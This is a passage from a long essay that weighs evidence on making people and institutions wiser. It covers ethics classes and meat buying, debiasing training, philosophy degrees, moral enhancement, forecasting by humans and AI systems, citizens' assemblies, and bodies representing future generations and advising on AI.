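Schwitzgebel had been wrong. The effect came from many students eating somewhat less meat, and hardly anyone became a vegetarian. In the 2020 experiment it showed no sign of fading over several weeks. The effect without the video is less certain. The fall from 50 to 47 per cent could easily be due to chance, though when the researchers counted purchases of every size, meat's share fell from 30 to 25 per cent, which was barely statistically significant.

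It is also unclear how much of the change argument caused. In 2020, 43 per cent of students in the meat class agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity class. But students' opinions only weakly predicted what they bought, so disgust or the example of other students may have mattered as much as the reasoning. At the end of each class in the later experiment, students could secretly pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Between 5 and 79 per cent did so, depending on the class. In one class, a student stood up and announced the pledge, which seemed to encourage the others. The teacher's example was apparently not essential. All the teaching assistants for the meat classes in 2020 were vegetarians, but in 2023 purchases fell by about as much under assistants who ate meat.

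Economists at Occidental College, also in California, found a similar effect from a talk on meat, health and the climate. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of students' purchases, then gradually rose again over the year, though their 2023 follow-up reported a reduction lasting three years.

### How far the students' results qualify the professors'

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The class reduced students' meat purchases by about 6 to 9 percentage points. In the survey of professors, the confidence interval for the difference in meat-eating between ethicists and professors outside philosophy ran from 18.5 points lower to 2.2 points higher for ethicists. The survey and the receipts measure different things, but this interval is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the students'. Other philosophers are a less useful comparison, because many of them have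 met the same arguments.

The combined result for all 17 measures is much more precise, and the student experiments do little to weaken it. They concern one kind of conduct, which the researchers chose partly because success was likely. Most philosophers who write about factory farming think people should eat less of its meat, many students were already unsure what to think, and anyone who changes their mind can act on it at their next meal. Few other moral questions share all three features. Professors may also copy their colleagues, or have changed their habits as students, in which case another thirty years of study would add little.

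Even for meat, the wider evidence shows small effects. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), by Seth Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur, combined randomised trials involving about 87,000 people. The 112 attempts to reduce consumption, by argument and by other means, had an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations.

Charity would be a harder test of moral argument than meat, because people would have to give away money. In the 2020 experiment, students who had studied Singer's argument for giving were less inclined to avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. The researchers suspect that the argument may have annoyed the students or made them realise how much they would have to give up to follow it. They didn't measure donations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the class made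 these students more or less generous.

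## Whether people can be taught to be wiser

A fifty-minute class changed how much meat students bought, but differential intellectual progress needs a broader effect. Training on one kind of problem would have to improve people's judgement about others, and the improvement would have to last. Psychologists call the spread of a skill to untaught problems "transfer", and early training programmes mostly failed to achieve it. Even experts struggle with transfer. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) point out in *Debiasing Decisions* that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge.

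### Keeping a diary in the third person

People reason less wisely about their own problems than about other people's, so Grossmann's team tried having them write about themselves in the third person. Someone called Chris would write "Chris feels" instead of "I feel".

In the first of two trials in *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021), researchers asked 149 Canadians, most of them students, to keep a diary for four weeks. They randomly assigned about half to write in the third person and the rest in the first. A week before and a week after the diary period, participants described a recent conflict of their own. Raters who didn't know who was in which group scored the descriptions for wise reasoning.

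Only the third-person group improved, but the difference between the two groups' final scores could easily have been due to chance. The second trial had 406 participants, lasted a week and included a third group with no instructions about pronouns. Every group improved, but the third-person group improved about twice as much as the others and had higher final scores. The method accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in those scores, though.

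Participants had to reason about a new conflict, so there was some transfer, but only from one personal quarrel to another. The second trial measured the effect just a day after the training. Grossmann and colleagues don't know whether the diary would help with politics, conflicts between groups or financial decisions, and they want independent replication. *Wisdom Reconsidered* (2025) gives a reason for caution about such transfer. It treats wisdom as a process that depends on the situation rather than a fixed trait, so a person could learn to think well about family arguments without becoming wiser at work.

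Other trials have tried to increase kindness, emotional control or spirituality, which some psychologists count as components of wisdom. *Outcomes of Randomized Clinical Trials of Interventions* (Lee, Bangen and colleagues, 2020) combined these trials and found benefits, though the studies varied widely and showed signs of publication bias. None of these qualities is much like the foresight people need to handle a new technology.

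### Training against bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It helped lead American intelligence analysts to conclude wrongly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. An American intelligence research agency later paid for the experiments by Morewedge and colleagues, who tested whether a single training session could reduce this and five other biases.

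Participants either watched a half-hour video or played a detective game for about an hour. Both explained the biases and how to avoid them, but the game also led players to make biased decisions, showed them their mistakes and made them practise. The researchers tested everyone before and after the session, and again two or three months later. The table shows how far bias scores fell from their starting level.

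| Training | Straight afterwards, per cent | Two or three months later, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: game | 46 | 35 |
| First experiment: video | 19 | 20 |
| Second experiment: game | 32 | 24 |
| Second experiment: video | 26 | 19 |

People who watched the video were better at identifying biases straight afterwards, but the players were usually better at avoiding them, so identifying a bias and avoiding it are evidently different skills. The game taught three forms of confirmation bias, but players also improved on three others, and those gains were just as lasting.

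These effects are large, but the experiments had no untrained group, so no one can tell how much people would have improved just by taking similar tests again. About a fifth of the participants also missed the last test.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested the game on 290 graduate business students in Paris. In an ordinary class, the students had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Students could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in the cold only if they compared two awkwardly drawn graphs. Nobody told them the case was connected to the game.

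Of the students who had not yet played the game, 72 per cent made the wrong decision and chose to race. Of those who had played, 59 per cent still did. That is a relative reduction of about 19 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 29 per cent. The effect was about as strong among students who had played more than six weeks earlier.

The students had also chosen their own training dates, so the more careful ones might have signed up earlier. The trained group did score higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues found the same effect after adjusting for these scores and for grades, and again among the 50 students who played within a day of the class. Their study is good evidence of transfer, but a randomised trial with a plan published in advance would be better.

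Newer work suggests that the typical effect is small. Michael Noetel and others found an average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations across 41 studies of debiasing in education. A typical trained student would then resist bias better than about 60 per cent of untrained students. That is useful, but it is a smaller effect than the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) implied when it announced that the research showed training can reverse erroneous thinking. A single session has also reduced confirmation bias among professionals who assess national risks, so the benefit isn't confined to students.

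Longer courses may do more. According to *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (2026), students who spent a semester practising rules of good reasoning showed much less bias than students in other philosophy classes. The difference exceeded 0.8 standard deviations for four of the five rules and lasted up to 16 months. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. The course trained students to recognise when a rule applied in contexts where they tended to miss it, which transfer seems to require. But if students chose their own classes, some of the difference may have existed before the course.

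### Philosophy degrees

A philosophy degree involves a lot of practice in reasoning, and its graduates do very well on tests. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, reviewed the earlier research and found no strong evidence that the degree caused these results. Students in the first week of an introductory course were already far more reflective than average.

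A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez had better data. In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025), they analysed the records of 649,511 American students, including 4,843 philosophy majors. They found clear evidence that philosophy attracts good thinkers. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57 per cent greater odds of choosing philosophy.

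Among students who had started college with similar scores, philosophy majors finished 0.48 standard deviations ahead of other students on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for graduate school, and 0.35 ahead on the LSAT, the law school test. They ranked first among all majors on both. On questionnaires about intellectual habits and openness to other views, they were ahead by 0.24 and 0.21. They did no better than other students in mathematics, which suggests that they had not simply worked harder at tests in general.

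The comparison adjusts for where students started, but not for how fast they would have improved anyway. Someone who chooses philosophy may love reading and arguing, and would have kept doing both while studying chemistry. The SAT also has no section on logic, so it may not show which students were already good at it. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge this problem with the SAT, and suggest giving students the same test at the beginning and end of college. They think a randomised experiment is unlikely, since few students would accept a randomly assigned degree.

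A philosophy degree probably improves reasoning somewhat, but it's unclear whether it makes people wiser. In *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, a popular article about the research, Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) say they can't tell whether graduates use their skills for truth and justice or for "personal gain and glory". The American Philosophical Association funded the research. Aristotle would have called graduates who seek only gain and glory clever rather than wise. The finding that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues gives little reason to assume that better reasoning brings better aims.

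### Liberal education and a new purpose for universities

Tomasik wants more people to study the humanities and social sciences because they contain insights into human values and how people come to cooperate. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he raises the objection that people's values and beliefs hardly matter, since lobbyists, donors and opinion polls constrain even political leaders. He answers that leaders keep some freedom of choice, and that ideas influence donors and voters too. For example, the founders of the major religions changed history in ways that were not inevitable. This shows that ideas can matter a great deal, but not that a broader curriculum would produce the right ones. The philosophy data are probably the closest thing to a test of his proposal, but they cover only one subject.

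Maxwell would go much further and reorganise universities altogether. Maxwell (2005), in *A Revolution for Science and the Humanities*, argues that they should aim at wisdom, with knowledge as only one part of it. His case rests on four rules for solving any problem:

1. State the basic problem, and keep improving the statement.
2. Propose possible solutions and criticise them.
3. Break the problem into simpler, specialised ones where necessary.
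4. Keep the specialised work and the basic problem connected.

If the purpose of universities is to improve human life, their basic problems are problems of living, such as poverty and war. Maxwell thinks universities follow the third rule brilliantly and neglect the others. To reduce road deaths, for example, a university might have experts on brakes, concrete and head injuries, but nobody whose job is to ask how a city could need fewer cars. Under his plan, social scientists would propose and criticise policies and ways of life, and this work would be more fundamental than natural science. Scientists would debate the aims of their research with the public. Universities would become something like a civil service that works openly for the people.

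Maxwell's main evidence is that the harm people do has grown with their knowledge. Wars killed over a hundred million people in the twentieth century, compared with about twelve million in the nineteenth, and population growth explains only part of the increase. These figures show that science made people more dangerous, but they don't show that differently organised universities would have restrained them. Many academics already work on problems of living. Schools of public health, for instance, start from the question of how to keep people well and draw on whatever sciences they need. Comparing such schools with conventional departments would be a fair test of Maxwell's idea, but he doesn't do this. People might also trust researchers less if recommending ways of life were their official task.

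### Changing people biologically

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that any sort of education will be enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue for research into moral enhancement by biological means, such as drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution gave people moral feelings suited to small groups, so they care mostly about those close to them and about the near future.
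2. Technology now allows a few people, or millions acting together, to do enormous and irreversible harm.
3. Democracies can't easily prevent this, because voters with the same feelings reject politicians who ask for large sacrifices on behalf of strangers or future generations.
4. Moral education is too slow and too weak to change people in time.
5. Altruism and a sense of fairness have a partly biological basis, so biological means might strengthen them.
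6. People should therefore look for such means, to use alongside education.

The small effects of most training support the fourth premise. The first is more doubtful. Buchanan and Powell think people evolved to be adaptable, and hundreds of thousands of Britons campaigned for enslaved strangers. In an earlier paper, from 2008, Persson and Savulescu warned against making people more intelligent before making them more moral, because greater intelligence would help the worst of them build weapons. This applies the idea of differential intellectual progress to the brain. Tomasik is less sure, and lists cognitive enhancement among the things that could do good or harm.

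John Harris, a British philosopher, objects that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. He borrows the idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God makes people able to stand but "free to fall". Harris sees no virtue in doing good if one could not have done otherwise. He also thinks that acting well takes judgement, which stronger feelings can't supply. A more sympathetic official, for example, might give more jobs to her friends. He would rather improve people's reasoning.

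Persson and Savulescu reply that some people are already so kind that they could never bring themselves to torture anyone, and nobody thinks they are unfree. A drug that made others more like them would change what people want without choosing for them. This reply seems right for a mild drug, but it doesn't work for another of their examples, an imaginary machine that reads everyone's thoughts and steps in whenever someone is about to decide to commit a terrible crime. They accept that the machine would take away some freedom, but think the loss might be worthwhile. For anyone worried about lock-in, it also matters who would control the machine.

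A more immediate difficulty is that no known drug does what is needed. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, was once the most promising candidate. In a 2005 experiment, 13 of 29 men who inhaled it trusted a stranger with all their money in a game, compared with 6 of 29 who inhaled a placebo. In 2020 other researchers repeated the test with 677 men and found no overall effect. There is also some evidence that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, which would worsen the problem in the first premise.

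In one experiment, the antidepressant citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. A believer in strict moral duties could call that an improvement, while a consequentialist could call it a decline. Researchers would therefore have to decide which moral judgements are better before they could tell whether a drug had improved people's judgement.

The people who most need a drug for moral enhancement would be the least likely to take it. Persson and Savulescu therefore suggested in 2008 that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it is safe. A government would then be changing its citizens' motives by force, and it would need great wisdom to be trusted with that.

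### A few people under pressure

Small improvements in reasoning could matter most when a few people make a decision that affects everyone. Suppose five managers vote on whether to race in the Paris case, and each is as likely to be wrong as the students were. If they judge independently, an untrained group will make the wrong decision about 86 per cent of the time and a trained group about 66 per cent. Training lowers the group's error rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 13 for each member.

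If a single objection is enough to stop the race, the untrained group will go wrong only about 20 per cent of the time, and the trained group 7 per cent. Giving every manager a veto therefore prevents more bad races than training them all and letting them vote. These figures exaggerate the benefit, because vetoes would also stop some safe races and real colleagues influence one another. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers objected because of the cold, but their managers overruled them.

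The trials also didn't test people in a crisis. The students in Paris were dealing with an imaginary racing team and had nothing to lose. Grossmann and colleagues note that bad events narrow people's attention, which makes it harder to reason wisely when it matters most. An official who does well in a seminar may do much worse during a missile alert.

Education is also slow to reach people in power. The average member of the US House of Representatives is about 58. If every American university changed its curriculum in 2027, the first eighteen-year-olds to benefit would reach that age in 2067. Some could be working as engineers or junior officials within five or ten years. Only short courses for people already in office would be in time for decisions that might come sooner. In Paris, 316 of 318 students volunteered for the free training, but ministers and chief executives may be harder to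 persuade.

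## Better decision-making in governments and other institutions

Changing institutions may make civilization wiser faster than changing people would. Students taught a better curriculum take decades to reach positions of power, but a new rule can take effect within months and also binds future officeholders. A few governments and companies will also make most of the important decisions about dangerous technology, so even small improvements in how they decide could matter a great deal.

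80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that help the world, makes this last argument. According to its *Improving decision making in key institutions*, perhaps 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the most promising reforms. The charity thinks this work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it is less confident about this than about AI safety or nuclear risk, partly because the people it consulted disagreed a lot about what to do.

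### What the cause covers

Institutional decision-making is how governments, companies and international bodies gather information, form judgements and act on them. 80,000 Hours lists possible improvements that include forecasting, prediction markets (where people bet on future events), procedures for group discussion, company governance, voting reform and representation for future generations. Each might lead to better decisions, but they have little else in common, and evidence that one works is little evidence that the others do.

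Moss, Clayton and Green date interest in improving institutional decision-making (IIDM) to a profile that Jess Whittlestone wrote for 80,000 Hours in 2017. Others in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, soon found the label hard to use. The IIDM working group conceded that the idea could seem "fuzzy or overly broad". It later became the Effective Institutions Project and asked 74 people what the cause should include. In its *Refining improving institutional decision-making as a cause area*, the median respondent considered five of nine fields fully in scope. Research on which goals to pursue had the least support, although 62 per cent thought it at least somewhat in scope.

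The group's working definition had covered both the technical quality of decisions and their fit with the values of effective altruism. Most of the 43 people who commented on the definition disliked the second part, often because they thought it would make outsiders suspicious. But if wisdom requires good aims, a reform that only helps institutions achieve their existing goals provides at best half of what differential intellectual progress requires.

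### Four links in a chain

Research improves a decision only if someone produces sound analysis and the people in charge receive it in time, believe it and act on it. Suppose the chance of sound analysis is 0.5, and the chances of the next three steps, each if the earlier steps have happened, are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. Analysis would then improve about three decisions in a hundred (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03).

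If the analysts never made a mistake, the result would only double, to 0.06. Raising all four chances modestly, to 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, would bring it to 0.072. These numbers are invented, and in practice the links affect one another, since forecasters with a good record, for example, are easier to believe. But the calculation shows how an institution could spend heavily on analysis and see little change in what it does.

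The analysis still matters, because it is dangerous for policymakers to receive, believe and act on analysis that is wrong. American policymakers believed the mistaken intelligence they received about Iraq's weapons and went to war. 80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* adds that the agencies' phrase "highly probable" was ambiguous. One reader might take it to mean 70 per cent and another 95.

### Producing better analysis

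Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked political professionals to estimate the probability of events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even random guessing, according to results he published in 2005.

Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers then studied how to improve forecasts. In 2011 the intelligence research agency that later funded the debiasing game started a tournament between university teams. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, won. They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A person who gives 80 per cent to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and lower scores are better.

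They also randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different conditions to measure what each method contributed. Less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent in each of four years. People in teams were about 23 per cent more accurate than people who worked alone. The project tracked everyone's results and each year put the best 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own. If these people had just been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average the next year, but they didn't. Mellers and others found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days away, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

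Intelligence agencies have relied more on structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for avoiding bias. In the best-known one, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Few of these techniques have been rigorously tested. In 2019 Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not. The technique did not clearly reduce confirmation bias, and it may have made the analysts' judgements less consistent and less accurate. However, the sample was small, and the analysts skipped some of the steps. In related work, Mandel and others improved accuracy substantially by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then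 averaging them across analysts.

Researchers could discover all this because the questions had answers they could check. 80,000 Hours regards recognising good reasoning as an open problem when nobody can check the answer. A tournament can reward officials for correctly predicting how many refugees will arrive, but not for being right about how many a country ought to accept.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

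The best AI forecasters are now roughly as accurate as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, which have clear answers and usually resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model in its sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). That is about the difference between assigning a probability of 68 per cent and 72 per cent to the actual outcome. The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up already.

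ForecastBench, the institute's continuing test, takes some questions from prediction markets and others from databases on subjects such as finance, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Nobody knows the answers when the systems make their forecasts, so the systems can't have memorised them. The comparison with people is weaker. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' results come from a single exercise in 2024, and that the institute has to rely on statistical extrapolation to compare them with the systems. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it is right that the comparison was not a live contest.

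Results from live contests are similar. In September an AI won the seasonal cup on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a different Metaculus contest, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question. Chance could easily explain so small a margin, whereas the professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals in the 2026 contest still did better than every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten, so institutions can't get top results by averaging whatever systems are available. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political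 questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close.

AI has made good forecasts far easier to get. A team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Several companies are now developing forecasting. 80,000 Hours had earlier asked why companies hadn't done more of this if forecasting was as valuable as its supporters claimed. One of these companies, FutureSearch, bets on a prediction market when its AI's forecast implies the price is wrong, and made 6 per cent on $100,000 in about three months. If businesses will pay for better forecasts, philanthropists can do more good by helping governments use them.

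But governments mostly need a harder kind of forecast, such as how a policy would change crime or unemployment compared with what would happen without it. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. A bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then continue after it takes office, so an opposition victory would predict a bad economy without causing it. To study the problem, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. In the game, unlike in a real country, they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

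Forecasts about AI have been especially poor. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Asking specialists instead may not help much. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on particular dangers, about risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Forecasts several decades ahead are even harder to check, and they matter most for avoiding irreversible mistakes.

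### Getting analysis read and believed

Much analysis never reaches anyone. In 2014 two World Bank economists, Doerte Doemeland and James Trevino, found that about 31 per cent of the bank's policy reports had no downloads and about 87 per cent had no citations.

People who do read the evidence may still not draw the right conclusion from it. The World Bank also tested how well its staff interpreted a table of numbers. About 65 per cent read it correctly when it was presented as data on a skin cream, but only about 45 per cent did when the same numbers were presented as data on minimum wages, and the mistakes tended to favour what people already believed. The staff already had plenty of training in statistics, so more of it would probably not have solved the problem.

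From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for their own staff. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found in 2018 that its forecasts were more accurate than the probabilities readers drew from the agencies' written reports on the same questions. The agencies closed it anyway. Written reports were an established part of how officials worked, with editors who approved them and readers who expected them. The market's forecasts were numbers on a website, without that editorial process or readership. An AI forecaster could easily have the same problem.

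### Getting evidence acted on

Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini tested whether research changes policy in an experiment with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one part, mayors and other officials were willing to give up something of value to learn the results of studies. They changed their beliefs when they heard the results, and gave more weight to larger studies.

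In the other part, which covered 1,818 municipalities, the researchers randomly chose mayors to invite to a session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, which good studies had shown to work. More than a year later, learning about the research had made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters, an increase of about a third. The result, published in 2021, is encouraging because it shows that telling officials about research can change what their governments do. But the letters were easy to adopt, since they were cheap and politically harmless and brought in money.

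Results were less encouraging in the United States, where Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 cities had tested changes to letters and other messages, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid bill. The cities had agreed to the trials and seen the results for their own residents, yet they adopted the tested change in only 27 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Whether the city already sent the message before the trial mattered most. Cities kept changes to existing messages about 67 per cent of the time, but kept new messages only about 12 per cent of the time.

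The likely explanation is inertia. Once someone changes the wording of a monthly letter, the new version keeps going out unless someone changes it back. A new letter needs a budget and a staff member. Reformers should therefore look for an existing procedure, such as an annual budget review or a licence application, and add the better analysis to it. This advice is less useful for a new technology, because governments may have no procedure to change.

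80,000 Hours suspects that overcoming bureaucratic barriers may matter more than inventing better techniques. It also concludes that people who think one problem is much more urgent than the rest should usually work on it directly. Someone worried about climate change, for example, could study why voters neglect the future, but would probably do more good by finding cheaper ways to cut emissions.

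### Citizens' assemblies and an AI mediator

Elected politicians sometimes avoid a question because any answer will lose them votes. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear experts and discuss such a question over several weekends. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens considered the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2017 nearly two-thirds of them favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. The next year, 66 per cent of voters in a referendum chose to repeal the ban.

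In 2019, James Fishkin and others tested how such discussions affect opinion. They brought 523 American voters together for four days and compared them with 844 who stayed at home. The Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided the two parties most sharply. However, the study measured opinions, and no law depended on the results.

French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government rejected or weakened many of them. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. In Ireland, the government altered the wording that a later assembly had recommended on the family and care, and in 2024 voters rejected both of the resulting amendments by more than two to one. Assemblies seem to improve the quality of discussion fairly reliably, but whether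 they change decisions depends on what politicians have committed to do with the results.

Assemblies are also small and expensive, so researchers have tried to use AI to help larger numbers of people find common ground. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early attempt in 2024, using a language model from 2022. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest support. The members criticised it, and the system revised it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were other participants who were paid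 extra to do well, so the study doesn't show that the system would beat a professional.

In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar on a real question, its plans for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 residents took part online and cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas, and AI from Jigsaw, a part of Google, sorted the results. At least 80 per cent of voters agreed on more than 2,000 of the ideas. Officials got a much wider range of opinion than a public meeting would have given them. But the participants were self-selected, people agree most easily about proposals that nobody has to pay for yet, and wording that everyone can accept may just be vague.

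### Institutions for people not yet born

Future people can't vote or pay lobbyists, so governments have little incentive to protect them. The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill argued in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021) that politicians neglect the future because they know too little about it, care too little about it, and can lose elections for imposing burdens now. They proposed four reforms: research institutes inside government, citizens' assemblies that speak for future people, compulsory assessments of how new laws will affect future generations, and an upper house of parliament to represent those generations. No country has created such an upper house, but several have tried milder versions.

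Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could demand information from the government and delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the office. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate complaints and intervene against environmental damage. Under a new constitution in 2012, the government reduced the post to a deputy's job with weaker powers.

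Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner advises public bodies and reviews their work but can't overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway, costing more than £1 billion, that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister gave its cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so how much the commissioner's opposition contributed is unclear. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993, which also mostly studies and advises.

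The two offices that could obstruct a government lost that power within a few years, while the two that mainly advise have survived. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but this pattern is what one would expect if current politicians decide the fate of offices meant to constrain them. A future-generations office may therefore need protection that a single parliamentary majority can't remove, though this would also make the office harder to correct if it did its job badly.

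### Expert panels on AI

After a 2023 summit in Britain, thirty governments backed the International AI Safety Report, a shared review of the evidence on AI's risks. About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The experts summarise what researchers know and disagree about, but deliberately don't recommend policies.

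The experts timed both editions for international summits, so officials certainly received them, but there is much less evidence that anyone acted on them. Governments met in Paris a few weeks after the first edition, and their final declaration contained little about severe risks. The United States and Britain declined to sign it. The experts may have helped officials understand the subject or given regulators a common vocabulary, but no major decision clearly resulted from their work.

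A smaller panel in California had a more visible effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of large AI models in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. In June 2025 they recommended, among other things, that companies publish more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener amended a new bill to reflect their recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September. He might have accepted a milder bill anyway and used the experts' advice to justify it. Still, the governor had asked for their advice and had the power to act on it, and a legislator already had a bill that could include their recommendations. The international experts had neither advantage, since thirty governments can hardly agree in advance to follow advice some of them may dislike.

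### Better tools for bad aims

The main objection to improving decision-making in general is that making a harmful institution more competent will usually make the harm worse. A more accurate forecast can help a health ministry prepare for an epidemic, but it can also help an army plan an invasion.

If nine institutions each do 1 unit of good and a tenth does 12 units of harm, the total is −3. A new method that makes all ten 10 per cent more effective lowers the total to −3.3. If the tenth does only 5 units of harm, the same method raises the total from 4 to 4.4. So improvements that help all institutions equally are worthwhile only if institutions do more good than harm overall, counting the powerful ones for more. That may well be true, since most institutions exist to benefit somebody and few exist to hurt people, though a small number of very harmful ones could outweigh the rest.

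The choice of institution therefore matters. In two surveys by the Effective Institutions Project, its network of experts considered the American federal government the most important institution in the world. An earlier analysis by the project looked for the institutions that offered philanthropists the most leverage over the next 10 to 100 years. Its top ten included the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, the American president's office, Amazon and OpenAI, and hardly anyone would want all four to become better at achieving their goals.

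Supporters of neutral methods can answer that bad governments benefit less from them, because good analysis requires people who are free to report bad news, and these governments often punish people who do. This was a strong answer when all analysts were human. But an AI forecaster might give a dictator accurate, unwelcome advice in private, without his having to tolerate independent officials.

Better forecasting could also speed up an arms race, as Tomasik fears in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He takes the idea of improving forecasts from the researcher Carl Shulman, who hoped it would help governments react more sensibly to AI. Tomasik doubts that it would help people who mainly want to reduce suffering as much as philosophical work would, because philosophy seems more likely to encourage compassion and tolerance.

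Accurate information doesn't always make rivals more aggressive. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had very few, and intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. This removed the main public argument for a rapid build-up, and leaders believed the new estimate. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In this case better analysis neither caused the arms race nor stopped it, which fits the earlier point that rivals' incentives can matter more than what they know.

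### Changing what institutions want

The alternative to neutral tools is to change an institution's aims or to help only institutions whose aims are already good. This avoids strengthening bad institutions, but it provokes more resistance, because people who like the current aims will defend them.

OpenAI originally gave control of its business to a non-profit board whose duty was to benefit humanity, not investors. 80,000 Hours thought this was better than an ordinary company structure, but wasn't sure it was enough. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In 2025 the company reorganised so that investors could hold ordinary shares, although the non-profit kept the right to appoint the board. The directors had the legal power to put the mission first, but they couldn't use it against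 the wishes of employees and investors.

In politics, value-laden reform also becomes partisan. A commissioner for future generations who opposes a motorway will look like an environmental campaigner to the motorway's supporters. Bodies that try to be neutral can also be seen as partisan. From 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment gave the United States Congress expert advice on science, under a board with equal numbers from both parties. Some Republicans came to think it was biased, partly because its experts had criticised President Reagan's plan for missile defence. A new Republican majority abolished it in 1995 to save about $20 million a year.

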